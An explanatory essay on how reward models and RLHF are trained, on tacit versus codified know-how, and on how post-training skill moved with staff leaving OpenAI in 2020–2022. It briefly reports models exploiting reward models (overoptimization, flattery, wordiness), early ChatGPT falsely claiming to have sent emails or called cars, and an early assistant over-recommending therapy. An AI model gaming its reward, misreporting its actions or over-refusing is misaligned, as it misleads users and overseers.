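# Staff moves between AI companies and the transfer of reward-modeling know-how

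## How reward models are trained, and where the skill of training them can be held

Reward modeling is a technique for training an AI system on human judgments of its work. Engineers show people pairs of answers, record which answer they prefer, and train a second AI system, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model's scores then guide the first system's training. OpenAI used the technique to build ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022, and the other large developers of language models later adopted it.

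The people who do this work change employers often. A group of OpenAI staff left to found a rival, Anthropic, Meta recruited from its competitors on a large scale in 2025, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over engineers who had moved there. How much the new employer gains from such a move, and how much the old one loses, depends on where the skill is held. Some of it is in published papers, some is in people's heads, some is shared across teams, and some is in data and software that employees may not lawfully take with them.

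### From raw model to assistant

Developers first train a language model on a large part of the web to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the resulting model will continue any text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. A version trained further at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, answered in two sentences and stopped.

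Post-training is all the training done after a model has learned to predict text, to make it helpful, safe and capable at tasks. The classic recipe is the one OpenAI documented for its InstructGPT model in 2022, after several years of papers on the method. It starts with instruction tuning, followed by a loop of further training. In instruction tuning, the model is trained on roughly 10,000 sample questions with good answers, most of them written by people, until it reliably answers a question instead of continuing it.

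1. Developers pick a set of prompts and have the model write two or more answers to each.
2. Labelers, often contractors whom a data vendor recruits, read the answers and mark the one they prefer. These records are the preference data.
3. Engineers train a reward model on the records. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer at the end, so that it puts out a single number, the score, in place of a next word.
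4. The language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This step gives the whole procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.
5. Developers check for overoptimization, which means training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while real quality falls. They can ask people to compare answers from before and after the training, and run tests in which the reward model plays no part.
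6. They collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers and go round again.

InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, which are small numbers by later standards. The procedure relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Developers collect comparisons repeatedly because each model has its own phrasing and typical mistakes, and a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it saw in training. Lambert says the need for fresh data from the current family of models is poorly documented, though the technical reports on early versions of Anthropic's Claude and on Meta's Llama 2 both describe several rounds of collection.

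### The formulas

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of 0.69. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeler actually made:

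loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17, and the correction to the model's parameters is larger. Training repeats this over the whole set of comparisons. Most teams go through the data only once because a second pass tends to make the reward model memorize its examples.

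The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 0.69, so a score means nothing on its own. The spread of scores also varies from one reward model to the next, because training pushes scores further apart when labelers agree with each other than when they contradict each other.

Step 4 has a formula as well. If the language model simply chased the highest score, it would soon drift into kinds of text on which the reward model had never had any practice and where its scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the trained model drifts from its starting point. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions.) For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximize becomes

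r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty keeps the language model close to the reward model's training data, which prevents extreme overoptimization.

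The choice of β can change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. For example, answer A has a reward of 2.0 and a log-probability ratio of 5, which means the model in training is about 148 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. Answer B has a reward of 1.5 and a log-probability ratio of 1, so the model in training is only about 2.7 times as likely to write it.

| | Reward | Log ratio | Penalized reward at β = 0.05 | Penalized reward at β = 0.2 |
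|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 5 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.3 |

Answer A wins with the weak penalty and B wins with the strong one, with the order flipping at β = 0.125. Answer A may be an excellent reply that the starting model would almost never have found, or it may be full of flattery and bullet points that the reward model overrates. The formula can't distinguish these cases, so whoever sets β is guessing how far from its training data the reward model can be trusted.

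A team also cannot copy the value of β from someone else's paper, because reward models can score on different scales. If another reward model gave scores twice as large, 4.0 and 3.0, then answer A would win again at β = 0.2, by 3.0 to 2.8. The formula is public, but choosing β for a new model takes judgment and experiments that somebody has to interpret correctly.

Researchers have found a cheaper way to study how optimizing against a reward model can go wrong. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how Gao and colleagues (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. An experimenter can train an ordinary reward model on the gold model's choices, optimize against the ordinary model, and check whether the gold score still rises. A company with a real product has no gold model and has to rely on people's opinions,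 which cost money and arrive late.

### What had changed by 2026

Since 2022, developers have found substitutes for much of the human labor in this loop. That year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced many of the labelers' comparisons with those of a language model, which was given a principle from a written list and picked the answer that fit it better. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as before. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

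In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer directly, by comparing it with the correct result or running the code against tests. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 recipe of November 2024 named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it central to its R1 model in January 2025. For tasks with no single right answer, developers now write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and have an AI judge mark each answer against it.

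In June 2026 Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who had built post-training recipes together at the Allen Institute, reviewed the published recipes in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Lambert thought reward models were still used but were no longer the main target of the reinforcement learning, at least in what companies disclose. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then merge their skills into one model. Timbers cited Nvidia as an exception because it kept a traditional RLHF stage in its Nemotron 3 Super model and reported large gains from it. This made him suspect that fashion had driven part of the shift away from classic reward models.

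In 2026, "reward-modeling know-how" includes writing principles and rubrics, choosing judges and designing automatic checks, as well as fitting the Bradley-Terry formula. The principles, rubrics, judges and checks still only approximate what the developer wants, and a model can exploit any of them. For instance, AI judges tend to score their own writing higher. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but has biases that carry over systematically into the trained model. He also reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find synthetic data about as good.

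### The judgments that the formulas leave open

The Bradley-Terry loss is a single line of code. Practitioners spend their effort on other parts of the work, much of it on decisions that have no formula.

One open question is what to tell the labelers. The instructions are long documents full of corner cases and priorities, and small choices in them affect the finished model. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who then led its post-training team, gave an example in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024. Labelers usually judge one message at a time, so a short reply that asks a clarifying question looks incomplete beside a long one that covers every possibility. This may partly explain why chatbots are wordy. Another open question, which Lambert traces to Schulman, is whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge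 the answers, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

Screening labelers is another part of the skill. OpenAI hired different groups for writing and for technical subjects, and Schulman thought some of them were at least as good at the tasks as the company's own researchers, and more careful. He also suspected that some labelers were pasting the work into their favorite chatbot and copying its reply, in which case a team that didn't notice would be paying for a rival model's answers instead of human judgment.

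The mix of data is a third decision, and a few well-chosen examples can be enough. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a car. Schulman recalls that about 30 examples of the model explaining what it could not do were enough to stop this, even for abilities the examples never mentioned. Knowing how few examples are needed is valuable, because an outsider might have ordered 30,000.

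Buying comparisons from a vendor also requires good timing. Lambert describes a typical small contract, of about $500,000, that delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers expect to discard much of the early data and hope to see the data improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team without a working pipeline cannot tell the vendor what to change, so the vendor spends the last weeks comparing answers from a model nobody trusts. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used to train a final model.

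Someone also has to decide when to stop training and how to detect that a model is exploiting its reward. Excess length and heavy formatting are fairly easy to measure. Flattery is harder because the labelers themselves liked it. The published record offers little help with such settings. In early 2026, two Chinese laboratories released detailed reports on their models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. Both laboratories recommended changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, during training. Timbers noted in Interconnects that one advised lowering it and the other advised raising it. Both may be right for their own models. Lambert said in the same conversation that companies and nonprofits ask him for advice on post-training, but that he has little to offer unless he spends twenty hours a week on the details of their recipe.

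### Tacit, codified and organizational knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave this kind of skill its standard name, tacit knowledge. He argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people know more than they can tell. For example, someone can recognize a face or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules. Tacit knowledge is skill that a person has but has not written down, or cannot. Codified knowledge is the opposite, and here it means only knowledge written down well enough for a competent stranger to use, a standard that many published papers do not meet.

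The sociologist Harry Collins showed how large the gap can be. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced early in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed members of all seven, and later members of the North American laboratories the technique had come from. The laser was cheap and fairly small, a considerable literature described it, and there was little doubt about whether a given one worked.

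Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had been in contact with a laboratory that already had one running, through visits, telephone calls or people moving between laboratories. Usable knowledge had passed along twelve links, four of which involved someone moving for a long period as a visiting fellow, student or temporary colleague. Every laboratory that taught another had first built the laser itself, and two respondents described failed attempts to learn from a middleman who had all the details but had never built one.

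Secrecy was part of the reason. One scientist at the Canadian laboratory remarked that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. But the experts also did not know everything that mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to fire. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the capacitor mounted high up in a metal frame, and built theirs the same way.

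Experience also shows which details don't matter. The laboratory that supplied one laser design gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One group found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

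He did not claim that building the laser from print was impossible, and he admitted that a new, hands-on field suited his argument unusually well. Tacit knowledge can also become codified. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, lists ways this happens. Scientists may come to understand why a trick works and write it down, or somebody may package the whole procedure so that users no longer need the skill. Free software libraries for RLHF have done some of that packaging for post-training.

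The sapphire in that title is a second case, and it shows that little contact may be enough to pass on a skill. For about twenty years, a Moscow group had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time once set vibrating, but no Western laboratory could match the measurement. A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and hosted a Moscow physicist for another week, but still could not reproduce it. The measurement worked when he returned to Glasgow in June 1999, and a member of the Glasgow team soon repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present. The team's leader said the main thing they had learned was patience. They would have accepted a figure after a morning of identical results, but the visitor kept making tiny changes for days. The Glasgow team learned when to keep going without any of its members changing employer.

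Post-training differs from laser-building in at least two ways. Software can be copied perfectly, so an engineer with the right files does not need the hands-on skill of placing a capacitor. But a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, while a reward model that has gone wrong still produces rising scores. A newcomer to reward modeling may therefore not realize that anything has failed, which probably makes an experienced colleague more valuable than one was to the laser-builders.

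Organizational knowledge is know-how spread across a team's routines and division of labor, which no single member holds. Collins later made a related but broader claim in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. According to Taber's review, he argued that a very significant form of tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole, and that individuals draw on it without owning it. Organizational knowledge is easy to find in post-training, which can involve tens to hundreds of people. In Interconnects, Lambert said that the Allen Institute kept its recipe simple largely because it could not expand its organization as industrial laboratories do. Nvidia's team found that specialist models from very different training pipelines did not merge well, and attributed its trouble to developing the specialists and the general model in parallel. Avoiding this problem takes coordination between groups,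 which no single engineer could take to a new job.

Schulman used both terms when Patel asked him how much of a barrier good post-training is to competitors. He called it something of a moat because the work is complex and needs many skilled people: "There's a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge that's required." He led the team that did this work, so he had an interest in seeing it as hard to copy. But he added that a company can train its model on the outputs of someone else's, or use someone else's model as the judge in its comparisons. He thought the biggest companies probably didn't do this, because the terms of service forbid it and it would hurt their pride. He expected that smaller ones did it to get started, and said it let them catch up to a large extent.

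### Four places, and what a departure should do

Reward-modeling know-how can therefore be held in publications, individuals, teams and firm-bound assets. Firm-bound assets are those that departing staff cannot lawfully take, such as data, code, model weights, internal tests and contracts with labelers. The effect of a departure depends on where the know-how is held.

| If most of the knowledge is in | The old employer should | The new employer should |
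|---|---|---|
| Publications | Lose little, since any competent replacement can read the same papers | Gain little beyond an extra pair of hands; companies that hire no one from rivals should catch up just as fast |
| Individuals | Get worse at whatever the leaver alone could do, until someone relearns it | Improve soon after even a single hire, despite different data and tools |
| Teams | Cope with single departures, but suffer when a working group leaves together | Gain little from scattered hires and much from a group that resumes its old division of labor |
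| Firm-bound assets | Keep its ability whoever leaves | Gain only after rebuilding the data, tests and contracts, unless someone takes them unlawfully |

People who leave take their skill with them, but colleagues who worked alongside them keep theirs. The Moscow group, for example, could still measure sapphire after Glasgow had learned how. So even if individuals hold the knowledge, a new employer can improve without the old one declining, provided the leaver had taught others. A finer test, suggested by Collins's middlemen, is to compare engineers who ran the training themselves with executives who supervised it. The engineers should bring more skill with them, however senior the executives.

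Some firm-bound assets stay useful much longer than others. Preference data ages quickly because it works best on the family of models that produced the answers, so last year's comparisons may be of little use to a rival with a different model. Labeler instructions and internal tests should stay useful longer. If an engineer remembers roughly what was in them, that knowledge is partly firm-bound and partly personal, because it came from company documents but is now in the engineer's memory.

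Real departures rarely provide a clean test of how much know-how moves with staff. A model released three months after its chief trainer leaves is still largely that person's work, so the effect of the loss can take some time to show. The delay at the new employer may be as long. The Allen Institute had an experienced team and a published example to follow, but needed about nine months after DeepSeek's R1 to release a reasoning model. Companies that recruit from rivals also tend to spend heavily on chips and data at the same time, and either could explain an improvement. Schulman's qualification adds a further difficulty, because if a company hires a rival's staff and also trains on the rival's outputs, its progress is weak evidence of the staff's value.

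## The 2020–2021 departures from OpenAI and the feedback-trained assistants that followed

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left the company at the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah, all of whom had worked at or with OpenAI. Other OpenAI staff, including Ben Mann and Amanda Askell, joined them.

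Some of the people who had developed RLHF for language models went to Anthropic, others stayed at OpenAI, and one moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. By September 2022 all three companies had described an assistant trained on human comparisons. The split roughly resembles a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers sort people into groups, but here people chose their own group and the groups kept talking to each other afterwards.

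### The shared work, 2017 to 2020

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the basic method together, on simulated robots and Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to teach behaviors that a person can recognize but can't easily write down as a formula, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair, usually within five seconds. A neural network learned to predict their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, adjusted to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The robot trained to earn a high reward as predicted by this network. Contractors judged new clips throughout training, which kept the robot from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Behaviors like the backflip took about an hour of human time.

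Two years later, eight OpenAI researchers applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and added a KL penalty, an idea from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. Labelers from the data company Scale AI picked the best of four texts. About 5,000 such choices were enough to teach the model to continue a story in a cheerful or a vivid style, and people preferred its text to the original model's about 86% of the time.

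The results for summaries were weaker. After training on 60,000 of the labelers' choices, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The labelers liked this, perhaps because a copied sentence is quick to check for accuracy. When choosing among four summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 46% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

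OpenAI's next team brought labelers' judgments closer to researchers' largely by changing how it worked with labelers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. When choosing between two summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team used labelers' choices to train models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

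By the end of 2020, much of the method was public. An outsider could read the loss function, the formula for the KL penalty and an account of how to manage labelers. Ziegler and colleagues had released code that worked with a small model, and Stiennon and colleagues had released 64,832 comparisons. A strong language model to train this way was much harder to get, because OpenAI had not published the parameters of GPT-3, its largest model.

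In a conversation between Anthropic's co-founders that the company published in December 2024, Dario Amodei recalled that the group scaled up its models because the small ones "weren't smart enough" for RLHF. The papers are consistent with this. The 774-million-parameter model had learned to copy, and in 2020 the larger of the two models wrote clearly better summaries. But larger models were also better at most other things, so the results are weak evidence of why OpenAI built them.

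### Where the authors went

Fourteen people co-wrote at least one of the three papers. The author lists, affiliation footnotes and acknowledgments of later papers show where most of them worked next.

| Author | Papers signed | Next role |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2017, 2019, 2020 | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | 2017, 2019 | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | 2017, 2019, 2020 | Co-author of InstructGPT; at the Alignment Research Center by March 2022 |
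| Jeff Wu | 2019, 2020 | Stayed at OpenAI; a primary author of InstructGPT |
| Long Ouyang | 2020 | Stayed at OpenAI; first author of InstructGPT |
| Ryan Lowe | 2020 | Stayed at OpenAI; co-led InstructGPT |
| Alec Radford | 2019, 2020 | Stayed at OpenAI; thanked for discussions on InstructGPT |
| Daniel Ziegler | 2019, 2020 | Thanked for infrastructure used in InstructGPT |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2019, 2020 | Signed none of the later assistant papers |
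| Chelsea Voss | 2020 | Signed none of the later assistant papers |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2019 | Moved to DeepMind; last author of its Sparrow paper |
| Jan Leike | 2017, at DeepMind | Moved to OpenAI; co-led InstructGPT |
| Miljan Martic, Shane Legg | 2017, at DeepMind | Signed none of the later assistant papers |

Only two of the fourteen, Amodei and Brown, went to Anthropic at this stage, and neither had been central to the language work. Ziegler and Stiennon were the two lead authors in 2019. In the 2020 paper, an asterisk marks the seven people from the team that ran the project, and Amodei's name has no asterisk. Brown is not listed on that paper. He was first author that year of the paper that introduced GPT-3.

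Askell co-wrote none of the three papers, but she did co-write the InstructGPT paper. According to a footnote in it, she did the work at OpenAI and had since moved to Anthropic. She is the only person who co-wrote both that paper and Anthropic's papers on its assistant.

OpenAI kept more of the people who had done the work. Ouyang, Wu and Lowe all came from the 2020 team, and Christiano contributed to InstructGPT before he left. The company also gained Leike, who moved to Anthropic in 2024. At DeepMind, he and five co-authors had written *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for the field. The InstructGPT team adopted that paper's definition of the goal, that a model should act in accordance with its user's intentions.

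### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic published its first paper on an assistant, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in December 2021, within a year of the company's founding. The work involved no reinforcement learning. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried the simplest methods first. They wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, and put them before every user's question. They then trained the model to answer as though the conversations were always there, so that the conversations no longer took up space in its input. They called this context distillation.

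Anthropic's researchers also trained reward models, which the company calls preference models. To reduce the need for human labelers, they first trained the models on public preference data, such as the popularity of answers on Stack Exchange and edits that reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. After this stage, a large model needed far fewer human comparisons. One of their test sets was the collection of summary comparisons that OpenAI had released the year before.

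OpenAI and Anthropic then each described a full RLHF system. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) presented Anthropic's version.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
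|---|---|---|
| Time since the 2020 summarization paper | 18 months | 19 months |
| Labelers | About 40 contractors, selected with a screening test | Online crowdworkers, selected by spot checks of their writing |
| Preference data | 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 ranked answers each | About 162,000 pairs: 118,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmfulness |
| Reward model | 6 billion parameters | Seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion |
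| Training before RLHF | Imitation of answers, on about 13,000 prompts | Context distillation |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO with a KL penalty and some continued training on ordinary text | PPO with a very weak KL penalty |
| Main result | Labelers preferred the largest model to GPT-3 85% of the time | Crowdworkers preferred the model to hired writers about 57% of the time |

The amounts of data are hard to compare directly. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so OpenAI's 33,000 prompts would give between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But those pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all together, the reward model memorized its examples in a single pass, so the team instead processed all the pairs from each prompt at the same time.

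Both companies followed the same RLHF loop and used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm OpenAI researchers had published in 2017, for the reinforcement learning. Both papers cite Stiennon and colleagues as the model for their approach. Each company kept in close contact with its labelers, OpenAI through a shared chat room and Anthropic through a Slack channel.

OpenAI and Anthropic differed on what to ask of labelers. OpenAI continued its 2020 practice of screening and training labelers and giving them detailed instructions, and its labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data would make up for less checking. Its researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but Bai and colleagues at Anthropic called their figure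 poor compared with OpenAI's.

The companies also treated harmful requests differently. OpenAI put helpfulness first in training, and InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm. Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke its models into bad behavior and pick the more harmful of two answers. This taught the assistant what to avoid but gave it no examples of handling a difficult request well, and some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues advised other developers to have workers choose the better answer instead.

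The reward models also differed in size. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model of 175 billion parameters could be unstable, so they used one of 6 billion even for their largest assistant. Anthropic used reward models of up to 52 billion, the size of its largest assistant, and had evidence that size helped. The team split its comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained an assistant against one and scored its answers with the other. The two scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model used in training gave higher scores, a sign of overoptimization. Larger reward models were more robust to this than small ones. The test needed no new human judgments, but it would miss any flaw that both reward models shared.

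Anthropic also found a regularity in how far training moves a model. For much of the training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point:

gain in reward ≈ c × √KL

Here c is a constant, so doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence. Bai and colleagues explained this by considering a small change to the model, of size d. The starting model was never tuned for reward, so the reward rises in proportion to d. The KL divergence is zero at the starting point and grows in proportion to d², so the reward grows with the square root of the divergence. They noted a similar pattern in OpenAI's 2020 results.

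The KL penalty hardly mattered in their runs. They set its strength at 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed under 100, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, scoring 0.1 higher raises an answer's predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to only 52.5%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

OpenAI's models did worse on several public tests after RLHF, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Strengthening the KL penalty did not solve the problem, but mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text recovered most of the lost performance. Anthropic saw a severe alignment tax only in its smaller models. Its models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored better on most tests after RLHF.

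Both assistants were much better than the models they started from. OpenAI's labelers preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Anthropic's comparison with professional writers deserves less weight, and Bai and colleagues urged caution about it. Many of the writers' questions were easy, and the researchers expected a skilled human assistant to be considerably more useful.

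### DeepMind's Sparrow

DeepMind, which had helped invent the method in 2017, gained a member of OpenAI's language team when Geoffrey Irving moved there. Irving had co-written the 2019 paper at OpenAI, and by March 2021 he was publishing with DeepMind researchers. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced an assistant called Sparrow that September, two years after OpenAI's summarization paper. Irving is the last author of the Sparrow paper, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher.

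Sparrow started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and a handwritten prompt that showed good behavior. Its designers broke good behavior into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." They took many of the rules from research on harmful language and consulted a legal expert on the ones about medical, legal and financial advice.

The human raters did two jobs. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best continuation. Their choices helped train reward models that predicted which answer people would like. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether they had succeeded. Those reports helped train a reward model that predicted whether an answer broke a given rule. Reinforcement learning then trained Sparrow toward both goals at once.

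Sparrow could also search Google and show the rater a passage that supported its answer. In some versions it wrote several answers, half with a search and half without, and the reward models chose between them. When Sparrow gave evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. But the training could worsen social biases that show up only across many answers, because each rule applied to one conversation at a time.

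This design was more elaborate than Anthropic's, which used a single reward model for all human feedback. Glaese and colleagues also asked about specific rules, where Anthropic had asked about harm in general, so they learned more precisely how the model was failing. They borrowed Anthropic's goal of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their method did not address honesty directly.

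The choice of algorithm suggests how much of a person's technique carries over when they change companies. At OpenAI, Irving and his colleagues had trained their models with PPO. DeepMind's Sparrow used advantage actor-critic (A2C), based on DeepMind research from 2016. Anthropic, where far more of the staff came from OpenAI, kept PPO. DeepMind probably already had software for its own algorithm and people who knew how to tune it, so one new colleague's experience with PPO would not have been a strong reason to switch. The steps around the algorithm, which the earlier papers had described, were much the same at all three companies.

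### What the founders took with them

Anthropic's founders started without labelers or a language model of their own, yet they published a working system only a month after OpenAI. This timing doesn't show that they carried RLHF with them, because the method was already in print. They may instead have brought a research program, trust in each other and experience with very large training runs.

The division of labor at Anthropic counts against the idea that the founders brought the method with them. Askell and colleagues listed each person's contributions to the December 2021 paper. Yuntao Bai and Anna Chen ran many of the preference-modeling experiments and wrote training and evaluation code together. Kaplan led the project and ran some of the first experiments. None of them had co-written any of OpenAI's three papers. Of the two contributors who had, Brown led the engineering that made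 large training runs efficient, and Amodei contributed "expertise and advice". People without a published record in the method therefore did much of the detailed work within a year, though they could consult Amodei, Brown and Askell.

In places, the April 2022 paper seems to follow a published recipe. Bai and colleagues describe their training in steps taken from Stiennon and colleagues. They used the reward model's raw score as the reward for simplicity, because earlier work had done the same, although they saw "no good reason" to and suspected that punishing bad answers more heavily might work better.

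Anthropic's treatment of labelers also suggests that its founders did not carry the craft of RLHF with them. OpenAI's main practical lesson between 2019 and 2020 was that labelers need close training before their choices match the researchers' own, but Anthropic chose looser supervision. Askell, who found and trained the workers for Anthropic's first experiments, had worked on InstructGPT, so Anthropic presumably knew of OpenAI's approach and decided against it.

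A clean comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic is impossible because the two companies kept in touch, and know-how could pass between them without anyone changing employer, as with Collins's laser-builders. Leike and Wu, both then at OpenAI, commented on a draft of Anthropic's first paper, and Christiano discussed the work with its authors. Mann and Kaplan gave OpenAI feedback on the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI also drew on Anthropic's ideas: Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models using a framework similar to Anthropic's "helpful, honest, and harmless."

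Other companies' assistants suggest that publication alone was not enough to spread the method. Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3, both from 2022, were trained on human feedback without reinforcement learning. Their teams also asked people to rate each answer separately instead of comparing answers, although Ziegler and colleagues had reported in 2019 that people found it hard to give consistent numerical ratings. Both teams could have read the same papers as Anthropic. None of the fourteen authors had worked on either system, but at least one had worked on each of InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow.

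Practical skill could explain this pattern, but so could conviction. Someone who has seen RLHF work is more likely to spend a year and a large budget on it than someone who has only read about it. The researchers also shared a longer-term reason to persist, which was to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2018, Christiano, Irving and Amodei had proposed doing this by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Four years later, Glaese and colleagues named debate as a possible next step for Sparrow, and Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a building block for several proposals for supervising more capable systems. Irving and Leike had each helped write one of these proposals before changing employers.

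The evidence of transfer is strongest for experience with large training runs. Brown and Mann were listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, and Kaplan and Askell were co-authors. Kaplan was also first author on an influential 2020 study of how language models improve with size. By December 2021, they and their colleagues at Anthropic had trained a 52-billion-parameter model in what Askell and colleagues called "a substantially similar manner to GPT-3".

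That run took about 1.2 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). Within its first year, Anthropic had therefore completed a training run more than a third the size of GPT-3's. RLHF took far less computation. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of GPT-3's total. Few groups in 2021 could have trained the underlying model, but a published method covered much of the training that came after. The founders also needed money for computers and raised it partly on the strength of their record, so it is hard to separate their skill from their reputation.

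Trust between the founders is harder to document. They recall that all of them pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and that everyone agreed as a matter of course. But they said this after the company had succeeded, when they had reason to remember the agreement as easy. Their account is still consistent with the founders already knowing how to work together, which would have saved a new company time whatever method it used.

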